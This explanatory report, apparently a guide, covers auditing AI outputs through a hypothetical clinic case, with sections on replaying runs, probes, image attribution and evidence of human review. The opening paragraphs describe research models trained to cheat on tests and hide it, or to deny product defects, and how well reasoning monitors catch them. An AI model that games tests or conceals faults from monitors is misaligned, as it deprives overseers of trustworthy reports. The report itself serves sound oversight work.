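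The researchers tested the new training on models they had deliberately made harder to monitor. One was a small coding model trained to cheat on its tests and hide it. Before the new training, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating. Afterwards, the monitor caught 37 per cent and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of honest solutions, and the model cheated in 27 per cent of attempts, down from 86 per cent. Another was a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. The share of its false denials that the monitor caught rose from 40 to 93 per cent, and the model made less than half as many of them.

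The training also helped with models that nobody had tampered with. Monitors predicted from partial reasoning whether a model would go on to give an unsafe response. On one set of harmful requests, their balanced accuracy (guessing would score 50 per cent) rose from 61 to 70 per cent for one monitor and from 64 to 75 per cent for another. The gains on two other sets were smaller.

These results are encouraging and give buyers a good reason to ask providers whether they train for this. But a monitor that catches 37 per cent of cheating misses most of it. Only whoever trains the model can use the method, so the clinic can't apply it to a model that its supplier rents.

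The experiments also used only text. The method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, whether or not the reasoning reflects the input, and this is a problem for photos. If the model writes "the edge looks smooth" and then advises waiting, the reasoning predicts the advice very well, and would do so even if the model had never received the photo. Training on photos would also require testing whether the reasoning changes when the photo does.

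When the researchers trained a model to reason more briefly, which makes it cheaper to run, its reasoning became less informative to a monitor. A provider could make the same change between versions of a model, so the results of any test of how useful the reasoning is should include the version tested.

### What an auditor may infer

Written reasoning, like a log entry, is strong evidence of what happened only if the model would have been much less likely to write it had something else happened. A statement that no photo arrived is good evidence of a failed upload, because a model that had received a clear photo would rarely write it. "The edge looks smooth" is weak evidence that the model examined the photo carefully, because it might write the same thing after a brief look or without having the photo.

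For the same reason, an explanation that doesn't mention the marks is weak evidence that they didn't affect the answer. When the polygon pictures carried only the misleading marks, 43 of the 50 explanations didn't mention them, and 40 of those 43 accompanied the wrong answer that the marks indicated. An auditor who approved every output whose explanation didn't mention the marks would have approved nearly all the errors. Most ordinary photos contain no such marks, so far fewer of the outputs approved this way would usually be wrong, but the explanations still wouldn't show which ones.

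For the clinic, the inferences might look like this:

| What the reasoning contains | What the auditor may conclude | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "No photo came through, so this describes a typical harmless mole" | The upload probably failed | The list of files in the model call |
| "The guideline says to book an appointment", followed by advice to wait | The answer contradicts its own stated grounds | The guideline passage and the message sent |
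| "The instructions are to avoid unnecessary appointments" | The instruction reached the model and may have affected the advice | The stored instructions, and a rerun without that line |
| "The edge looks smooth" | The description is wrong, if the photo shows a notch; the cause is unknown | A rerun without the photo |
| Nothing about the instruction | The instruction may still have affected the advice | A rerun without that line |

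The reasoning is therefore more useful for deciding what to check first than for establishing what caused the output. If it mentions one of the instructions, engineers can start an ablation like xAI's by removing that instruction, but if the output doesn't change, they still have to test the others.

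## What can be learned by running the system again or measuring inside the model?

To find out whether the instruction about unnecessary appointments led to the bad advice, an engineer has to run request 58213 again without it. But the assistant might give different advice on a second run even if nothing changed. The engineer should therefore start by replaying the request several times, running the same system on the stored inputs.

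### What a replay needs

The processing record should supply everything the model received, along with the settings and the exact model version. Putting the patient's photo and recording back through the app would be simpler, but it would test a different system because the app would retrieve today's guideline and use today's instructions. It would also look up the patient's history, which by April may show that another doctor removed the mole, and the assistant would then be unlikely to suggest waiting four weeks. The replay software has to supply the stored result of each retrieval and tool call instead of making the call again.

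If the assistant runs on a rented model, the clinic cannot store the model. Once the provider withdraws "skin-assistant-2026-02-10", nobody outside the provider can replay the case, so if a complaint arrives shortly before the withdrawal date, the case is worth replaying at once.

### Why the same request can get different answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Above zero, the choices depend on a random-number generator, which produces the same numbers again if it starts from the same value, called the seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only this kind of randomness, and that answers can also vary because of the model's arithmetic.

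Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the machine rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

To save time, a server processes many customers' requests in one batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to these batches. The order in which the software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two almost equally probable tokens, and everything the model writes after that point may change.

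The company sent the large open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten software was slower. On a smaller model, a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with further tuning.

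Later methods add less overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server answer quickly, then checks the tokens and redoes any that differ from the reproducible result. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the batch size and the space reserved for each request, so that a protected request goes through the same arithmetic whatever else is in the batch. When the other requests changed, 53 per cent of pairs of answers to the same request matched under ordinary batching, compared with all pairs under *BlockLock*. One version of the method slowed responses by 0.5 to 0.8 per cent.

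This guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of hardware, software and batch size. A different type of graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models, can also change the answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three GPU types, but only for the linear layers, which are one part of a model.

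Such a fix helps an auditor only if the provider was using it during the original run. Otherwise, 1,000 reruns could all produce the same answer and still not match the one in the log.

Many of the differences are harmless changes in wording. When Qi and colleagues varied the batches for 188 requests that required a tool call, only two calls changed. An auditor should therefore decide before the replay what counts as the same answer. For the clinic, the important distinction is probably between "see a doctor" and "wait".

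### Generated images

Image generators have the same problem. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with fixed prompts and seeds, comparing the picture each one made alone with the one it made in a batch. None of Emu3.5's 100 pairs matched exactly, and the differences were often large. HiDream-O1's pairs were identical at two of its three levels of numerical precision but clearly different at the third. Most of the changed pictures were as good as the originals, though some that contained digits or counters were visibly worse. For one model, changing the type of GPU altered the pictures about as much as batching did.

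Repeating a run with the same batch and set-up always gave exactly the same picture. A company could therefore show that its generator made a disputed picture, but it would need a record of the batch and the type of GPU as well as the prompt and seed.

### What a match or a mismatch proves

If a replay reproduces the clinic's draft word for word, the record probably contains everything that shaped the draft. The match doesn't show that the advice was sound, that the photo came from this patient or that the model used the photo. A model that didn't use the photo in March could produce the same text in the replay, again without using it.

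A mismatch proves much less. Suppose the engineer replays the request 20 times, and the assistant advises seeing a doctor in 19 runs and waiting in one. The logged advice to wait is then unusual but not suspicious, because it could easily have come up by chance. The variation would itself be an important finding, since it would mean the advice for this mole depended partly on luck.

If none of the 20 runs had advised waiting, the true rate of that advice could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 runs without it, the limit would fall to 1 per cent. The auditor would then have good reason to suspect that something was different in March, for example that the request had been misrouted like those at Anthropic, or that someone had changed the log.

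### Checking the logged answer token by token

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, test the logged answer directly instead of generating new ones:

1. The checker gives the model the stored request followed by the logged answer.
2. At each position, the model computes a score for every possible next token.
3. The checker adds the random numbers that the original seed produces, multiplied by the temperature, and finds the token with the highest total.
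4. The checker compares that token with the logged one:

gap = highest total − total for the logged token

The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same. Because the checker always continues from the logged text, a near-tie doesn't affect the comparison of later tokens. When the provider had run the right model with the right settings, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched despite rounding differences.

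Most tokens match even when something is slightly wrong, so the method needs a fair amount of text. It could detect a model whose numbers had been compressed to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, from about 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler kind of compression took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The clinic's draft has about 40 tokens (32 words), so checking it alone would reveal little, but checking 25 to 125 drafts of that length could reveal the subtler compression.

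The checker needs the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the details of the sampling method and every token the model wrote, including any hidden reasoning. The provider of a closed model can therefore run the check, but its customers can't.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which revealed 4-bit compression from two tokens. But a matching fingerprint can't prove that the model generated the text, because a dishonest provider could write any answer, run it through the right model and record the resulting fingerprint.

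### Taking the photo away

Replaying the conversation without the photo might show whether the photo affected the advice, which an ordinary replay can't do. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing the range of answers a system gives with and without an image. They argue that if removing the image doesn't shift the answers, the system isn't basing them on the image.

The engineer already has 20 runs with the photo, of which 19 advised seeing a doctor. Suppose 20 more runs, without the photo but otherwise identical, give that advice 18 times. Chance easily explains the difference, so there is no sign that the photo mattered. The patient's statement that the mole had got darker may have been enough to prompt the advice.

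Other results would have pointed elsewhere:

| "See a doctor" with the photo | "See a doctor" without it | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | No sign that the photo affects the advice |
| 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 | The photo makes the assistant more cautious |
| 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | The photo makes the assistant less cautious, perhaps because it misjudges the edge |

Twenty runs of each kind can reveal only large effects. With counts of 19 and 18, the photo could still raise the referral rate by about 25 percentage points or lower it by 15. If 200 runs of each kind gave the same percentages, the range would narrow to an increase of roughly 0 to 10 points.

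Even thousands of replays would be weak evidence about what happened on 3 March, because they measure only how the assistant tends to behave. In the replays it rarely advises waiting, as it did in the logged response, and on that occasion it may have relied on the photo and misjudged it.

The model may also use the photo in every run without the test detecting it. If the notched edge and the patient's words are each enough to prompt a referral, removing either one alone would not change the referral.

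Removing the photo can also change the task. A model may detect that the photo is missing and decline to answer, as Grok 4.7 often did in the tests by Han and colleagues. Such a refusal shows that the model can detect a missing photo, but not that it would have examined the mole's edge if the photo had been included.

Swapping the photo avoids this problem. The black and mismatched pictures that Ahmed and colleagues used to test whether models decline can also be used here. They define a model's grounding as the average difference between its answer probabilities with the right image and another image. The measure is zero only if the image makes no difference to the answers. For the clinic, the most useful substitute might be a copy of the patient's photo with the notch smoothed out. If the advice stays the same, the notch probably has little effect on it.

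Deleting random parts of a picture is less informative. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), researchers deleted 75 per cent of the image tokens before two models answered yes/no questions about objects, and accuracy fell only slightly. The remaining quarter may have been enough to answer the questions, or the answers may have been easy to guess.

For some tasks, removing an input shows clearly whether the model relies on it. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that open models answered 40 to 69 per cent of a set of questions correctly with the image and only 5 to 9 per cent without it. The test is better suited to surveying many requests than to investigating a single complaint. The clinic's managers could run 200 randomly chosen requests with and without their photos to learn how often a photo changes the advice.

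*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) gives a more detailed result by comparing each token's probability with and without the image as the model writes. If "smooth" had a probability of 80 per cent with the photo and 79 per cent without it, the photo contributed almost nothing to that word. The method measures the original run, but only if someone turned it on before the complaint.

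The clinic could also ask the assistant opposite questions about the same photo, such as "Is the edge smooth?" and "Is the edge notched?" If it answered yes to both, its description of the edge would deserve little trust. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed models two pictures that differed in one detail and asked separately whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. On the hardest pairs, Claude 4.5 Haiku contradicted itself 37.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 22.8 per cent, though newer models may do better.

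### Probes: measuring inside the model

As a model processes a request, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise some property of the model's behaviour from these numbers. The plainest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of a mirage = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

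Here the h's are activations, the w's and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

In June 2026, Ben-Levi and colleagues used probes to look for mirages in answers that models gave when they did have the image. They mainly studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL-32B (32 billion).

Nobody can tell from such an answer whether it is a mirage, so they used a rule to label the examples. They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model without the image said that it couldn't answer or that the image was missing, they labelled the answer given with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out the other cases as ambiguous.

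A probe could learn to recognise the topic of a question instead of a mirage. To prevent this, the researchers had another model reword each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. They trained one kind of probe on the activations from the run with the image, and another, the difference probe, on those activations minus the ones from a matching run without the image. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

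| Benchmark | Ovis, plain probe | Ovis, difference probe | Qwen, plain probe | Qwen, difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 97.4% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 68.0% | 71.0% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

To use the difference probe on one live answer, an auditor needs activations from two matched runs, one with the photo and one without. With saved activations from the original run alone, the auditor could use only the plain probe.

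The gap in accuracy between the two probes has a large effect on how many of their warnings would be right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are mirages and a probe is equally accurate on mirages and other answers. At 75 per cent accuracy, it would flag 75 mirages and 225 other answers, so only a quarter of its warnings would be right. At 97 per cent, it would flag 97 mirages and 27 other answers, so 78 per cent would be right.

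Even the better figure measures agreement with approximate labels. A model that examined the X-ray carefully could still give the same answer it would have guessed without the X-ray, and the rule would label that answer mirage-like. The run without the image helps determine both the label and the difference probe's input, which may make the probe look more accurate than it is. When the researchers tried two other labelling rules, accuracy dropped substantially. The radiology sets were small, with 98 examples for Ovis and 222 for Qwen. The tests also left out ambiguous cases, and a real answer might be one of them. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

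A probe can also find information that the model didn't use. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on pictures that showed more or fewer of something than usual. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly gave the usual number, a probe could still read the correct one from a middle layer in 62.5 per cent of cases. So even if a probe showed that the clinic's model had detected the notch, the model might still have written "smooth" because that was the more familiar answer.

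Another kind of probe works without access to the model that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a separate "observer" model processes the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer, and the probe uses the observer's activations. The clinic could use one to check whether its guideline passage supports the advice. It couldn't check the description of the mole this way, because the method covers only text.

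### Tracing an answer to parts of the picture

An auditor might also want to know which part of the photo led to the words "smooth edge". *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this. Its software, VTRACE, divides the photo into small patches and ranks them by how much each contributed to the answer.

It first estimates how much each patch or word contributes directly to each later token. A patch can also contribute indirectly, by affecting a word in the reasoning that then affects the answer, so VTRACE adds up all the possible routes:

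total contribution = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

W is the table of direct contributions, scaled so that the largest is about 1. Each further term covers routes one step longer, and γ sets how much the longer routes count. In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap. Counting only direct contributions ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches, following the single strongest route ranked it 51st, and adding up all the routes ranked it second.

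To test the rankings, the researchers removed the highest-ranked patches first and measured how quickly the probability of the model's original response fell. They also restored the patches in the same order and measured how quickly the probability recovered. On six benchmarks, VTRACE beat seven other methods, with an average score 9.3 per cent better than the next-best method's for removal and 6.8 per cent better for restoration. Removing the top patches had less effect when the model's answer was wrong, and wrong answers are usually the ones that interest auditors.

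These scores show that VTRACE ranks patches better than the methods it was compared with, but not that any particular map is right. If the map for the clinic's photo highlighted a shadow instead of the mole, the auditor would have a useful lead. A map centred on the mole's edge would be harder to interpret, because Lv and colleagues found cases in which a model attended to the right part of a picture but still described it wrongly. "A smooth edge" could be an error of that kind.

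### Who can run each test

| Test | What it requires | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, with the photo kept, removed or swapped | The stored request and the same model version | The clinic or its software company, while the version is available |
| Token-by-token check | The model's weights, the sampling details and all the tokens | The provider, or anyone if the model is open |
| Probes inside the model; tracing to image patches | The model's activations | The provider, or anyone if the model is open |
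| Probe on an observer model | The retrieved passages, the question and the answer | Anyone who has these records |

If "skin-assistant" runs on a closed model, the clinic would have to ask the provider to use a probe or trace the answer to the photo, and then rely on the provider's account of the result. An outside auditor could run the same tests on an open model, but the results might not apply to the model that wrote the patient's advice.

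## What shows that a person really reviewed the output?

None of these tests on the model would show whether the nurse looked at the photo before pressing "approve". The clinic's processing record for that step contains only the word "Approved". Police forces that use Axon's Draft One have had records with equally little detail. The software drafts police reports from the audio, but not the video, recorded by Axon's body cameras. Officers are supposed to correct the draft, fill in its bracketed gaps and sign a statement that they have reviewed the report.

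In July 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation based on Axon's manuals and on records from police forces. EFF found that Draft One saved neither its own draft nor any later version. Officers typically pasted the text into a police report, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. For any one report, the log showed only that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. An excerpt that EFF obtained from the police in Bishop, California, has one entry of each kind from 6 February 2025. An officer who checked every sentence against the recording could leave the same two entries, at the same times, as one who waited equally long and signed without reading the draft.

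Axon chose this design. One of its product managers told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and attorneys' offices. Another Axon official compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that officers don't have to save every version of a report they type. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a typed one, has two authors, the software and the officer, and so should leave two records.

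EFF opposes any police use of AI to write reports, but its reply to the word-processor comparison holds even for people who don't. The comparison works if the only question is what the officer now asserts, because the officer signs the final text and answers for it, but it doesn't help explain how a false sentence got in. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. The officer running the test caught the error. If an officer had signed that report and the draft was gone, a court could still show from the footage that the sentence was false. It could not show whether the software had invented the sentence, which would mean the officer reviewed it carelessly,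 or the officer had added it, which might mean the officer lied.

Unlike its customers, Axon could compare drafts with the reports officers submitted. *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes how the company uses a language model to make this comparison and summarise what officers changed, so that it can improve the product. Axon planned to remove personal details and keep the summaries for up to seven years.

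### California makes the first draft a record

A California law, SB 524, settles the argument in EFF's favour, at least for the first draft. The governor signed it in October 2025, and police agencies had until 1 January 2026 to adopt the policy it requires, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces, sets four requirements for any report that an officer writes wholly or partly with AI:

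- The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote some or all of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage behind the report.

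An auditor in California should therefore be able to compare the first draft with the signed report and check both against the recording. In a case like the Australian one, the auditor could then see whether the threat was in the software's draft.

But comparing the two texts shows only the overall difference, so if an officer and then a supervisor edited the report, an auditor can't tell who changed what. An earlier version of the bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), would have required the audit trail to name anyone who made changes, but the enacted law doesn't. And if a false sentence is the same in both texts, the comparison shows that the officer left it in, but not whether they checked it and misjudged it or never read it.

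The committee's analysis quotes the Peace Officers Research Association of California, which objected that the records would be costly and that the label would stigmatise officers' work even if AI had only corrected the grammar. The objection to the label has some merit, because the same sentence must appear whether the software wrote the whole narrative or a small part of it. But the retained draft should help a careful officer, since it shows how much they corrected.

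### What Axon changed and what it left alone

Axon responded with a feature that keeps the original drafts. The feature was released in December 2025, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May. It is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. Only US law enforcement can use it, so it wouldn't have helped the Australian police. The guide also describes a usage report that covers every user in an agency. In 2025, EFF had found no such usage report, and the police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the group they couldn't identify which of their police reports had started in Draft One.

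A second setting can undo the first by deleting a draft once the agency has deleted the footage behind it. An agency that keeps reports longer than footage would then lose the draft sooner than California's law allows, and Axon advises such agencies to leave the setting off.

Even with retention on, Draft One keeps only the original AI draft, not the officer's later edits. It also doesn't store what the officer typed or narrated before the draft was generated, although the log shows whether there was any typing or narration. Suppose a retained draft contains the words "he made a threatening gesture". Draft One has no access to the pictures, so if nobody on the recording mentions a gesture, either the officer's notes supplied it or the software made it up. Without the notes, an auditor can't tell which.

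The person who signs may not have been able to play the recording. In an earlier 2026 edition of the guide, Axon announced a new permission for viewing evidence video and images, which is set to "Prohibited" by default when an administrator creates a role. Until someone changes that setting, people with the role can read transcripts and generate drafts but can't play the footage. An officer who was at the scene can still check the draft from memory, and Axon's standard statement refers to the officer's "recollection of the reported events". But memory is a poor check on exact words, and a transcript can contain words that nobody said. An auditor should ask for the permissions in force on the day of the signature, because they show whether the signer could have checked the draft against the recording.

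### Squirrels and word counts

Draft One has optional checks meant to make officers read what they sign. One check inserts obvious errors into the draft, such as a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Phoenix began a three-month trial of Draft One in October 2026. In ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026), a city councilwoman presents the inserted error as the safeguard that stops officers from just ticking a box.

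It does give officers a reason to look through the text. But anyone can spot the squirrels without having been at the scene or heard the recording, so removing them doesn't show that the officer checked any facts. Real errors are occasionally this absurd. Sims reports in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated* that Draft One once picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer in Utah had turned into a frog. The officer editing the report caught the error. The invented threat in Australia was much more dangerous because it read like any other sentence in a police report.

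The results of this check also don't distinguish careful officers from careless ones. The software blocks any report that still contains an inserted error, so every submitted report has passed. The retained draft omits the inserted errors, so an auditor can't see which ones an officer had to find.

The other main check requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, which the agency sets at 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Agencies can enforce the minimum or only recommend it. Axon counts moved words as changed, so in a 400-word draft with a 10 per cent minimum, an officer could probably meet the requirement by moving a 40-word paragraph, without altering any facts. An officer who corrected the draft's most important error by changing "had made threats" to "had made no threats" would still be 39 words short. New text that replaces a bracketed gap also counts, so an officer might reach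 the minimum by filling in the gaps and leaving the rest of the draft unchanged.

Even signatures are incomplete evidence. In Axon's evidence system, an officer can copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software prompts the officer to sign. A missing signature therefore doesn't prove that the officer abandoned the draft. EFF adds that a bug let officers bypass the reading safeguards at least three times.

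### How people respond to a wrong draft

Weak checks matter because trained people often accept a wrong suggestion from software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

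These figures don't transfer directly to ordinary work, because the AI product was a simulation and few clinics would keep a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. However, the direction of the effect is well supported. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

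Effort seems to be part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. If the clinic's nurses have to open a second program to hear a patient's recording, many probably won't. Adding an explanation to the draft isn't a reliable fix, because the medical-education review reports that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

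Human review can also work very well. It reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other health care. In a trial described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed both entries, and the least experienced one left them in.

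Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the screen. They are also harder for AI reviewers to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. If the clinic's assistant had left out the warning to call about bleeding, the nurse would have read a fluent message in which every sentence was true.

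With results this varied, an auditor can't assume either that a review caught the errors or that it was a formality. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but don't give the reviewer the time, evidence or authority to exercise it. To rule this out, the auditor needs a review record, which is evidence of what the reviewer was shown and what they did, changed and decided.

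### What a review record should hold

For request 58213, a useful record of the nurse's review might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed it | The nurse's own account, not "clinic-app" | Whom to ask, and whether they had the training |
| What the reviewer saw | Draft and small photo on screen; recording never played; guideline never opened | What the nurse could have checked |
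| Time spent | Opened 09:31:34, approved 09:31:40 | Whether there was time to check it |
| Changes | None | Whether the nurse corrected anything |
| Reason | "Looks harmless" | What the decision rested on |
| Authority to refuse | Nurse may reject a draft or refer it to a doctor; target of 100 drafts an hour | Whether refusing was a realistic choice |

The first row needs stating, though it may look obvious, because the clinic's original log named only the app. For certain biometric systems, EU law requires the names of the people who verify matches.

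If the nurse had changed the draft, the record should contain both versions. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed format for work that people share with AI agents, would store the original, the edited version, a list of the differences, the reviewer, the reason, any policy the reviewer relied on, and the time. An optional marker separates edits that keep the assistant's decision from edits that change it. A nurse who rewrites "send another photo in four weeks" in plainer words keeps the decision, but one who replaces it with "see a doctor this week" changes it. An auditor who wants to know whether the assistant gives bad advice can count only the edits that changed the decision.

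Most systems that ask for a reason do so only when the reviewer disagrees. This makes agreement easier and leaves no explanation for the approved drafts, which are the ones that reach patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists requiring a reason for agreement and auditing a sample of agreements among the known remedies. But giving a reason can also become a formality. If a nurse enters "looks harmless" for 400 approvals in a row, the nurse is probably pasting it in.

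Better evidence comes from asking for the reviewer's judgement first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI that writes and tests software, recommends that reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. At the clinic, the nurse would look at the photo, listen to the recording and choose "see a doctor" or "wait" before the draft appeared. The nurse couldn't have copied the draft, so any agreement between the two would be independent. This would take perhaps half a minute per message, or about 80 hours a year for 10,000 messages, and the clinic could limit it to a random sample.

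The last row of the table needs evidence from outside the case. A policy that lets nurses reject drafts means little if a rejection takes ten minutes and the target is 100 drafts an hour. The auditor should ask for the targets, the length of the queue and the number of drafts each nurse has rejected, and find out what happened to nurses who rejected many. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that reviewers have real authority only if they can override the machine without harming their careers.

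### What review times can prove

Review time is most useful as evidence when it is too short for a full review. The patient's recording lasts nine seconds, so a nurse who had the case open for six seconds can't have listened to all of it at normal speed. We can conclude this without assuming anything about the nurse's attention, and it bears directly on the complaint.

A long review time proves very little, since the nurse may have been on the phone. The interval the software measures also matters. The filter passed the draft at 09:14:27 and the nurse approved it at 09:31:40, so a record with only those two times would make the review look 17 minutes long, even though the draft spent nearly all of that time in a queue.

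A fairly quick review can still be careful. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check whether a creditor's request for a default judgment meets the legal requirements. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. With the tool, reviewers spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 6 per cent. Good software can take a reviewer straight to the relevant evidence, so an auditor who treated every fall in review time as a warning would penalise organisations for improving their software.

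A record of which sources the reviewer opened is often more informative than how long the review took. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed drafts containing planted errors and could look up a limited number of facts in the source material. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The reviewer was a model and there were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, but a plausible false statement also looks fine to a person until they compare it with the source. For a police report or a patient's message, the number of times the reviewer played the recording is therefore worth logging, even if the software records nothing else about the review.

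### Why a low rate of changes is ambiguous

Managers who want a quick measure of review tend to count changes. Suppose the clinic's nurses correct harmful advice in 200 of 10,000 drafts a year, or 2 per cent. That number is the product of two others:

drafts corrected = faulty drafts × share of faulty drafts that nurses catch

Very different situations give the same result:

| Faulty drafts | Share that nurses catch | Drafts corrected | Faulty messages sent to patients |
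|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 200 | 0 |
| 333 | 60% | 200 | 133 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 |

The clinics in the top and bottom rows have the same change rate, even though the top one has excellent nurses and the bottom one has a serious problem.

Edit rates from real clinics are just as hard to interpret. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0 per cent of the words in 960 AI-drafted notes and left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. A physician at the bottom of that range may be signing notes unread, or may have simple cases that the software handles well. Specialty accounts for some of the spread, since the median was 8.3 per cent in family practice and 34.4 per cent among ear, nose and throat doctors. An auditor should at least compare reviewers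 who do similar work.

Change rates can also fall over time for reasons unrelated to attention. Axon's *Draft One Customized Rules* describes software that learns an agency's preferred terms and formatting from past drafts and reports, so that officers have less to edit. If the software works, officers who read just as carefully as before will still change fewer words.

Never making a change is more telling, given enough cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing its output. If 1 per cent of drafts are faulty, a nurse who has approved 50 in a row without changes has a 61 per cent chance of never having seen a faulty one, so the run shows little. For 500 in a row, the chance is below 1 per cent, and the nurse has almost certainly approved at least one faulty draft.

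*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers. For example, in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders sorted the changes that clinicians had made to AI drafts from 200 appointments. Changes to orders for tests and procedures were the most common, at 40.0 per cent, followed by symptoms at 30.3 per cent, while changes of style came to only 7.2 per cent. This is good evidence that those clinicians were checking the substance, which a count of changed words could not have shown.

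### Planting realistic errors

To find out which row of the table describes the clinic, the managers need to know what share of the faulty drafts its nurses catch. They can't get this from real drafts alone, because nobody has a list of the errors that the nurses missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad outputs to the stream of approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. At the clinic, the test might work like this:

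1. A dermatologist chooses 200 old cases and confirms that the advice in each was sound.
2. Someone makes one realistic and harmful change to each draft. "See a doctor this week" becomes "send another photo in four weeks", or the warning about bleeding disappears.
3. The software adds these drafts to the nurses' normal queue over several months, with the original photos and recordings.
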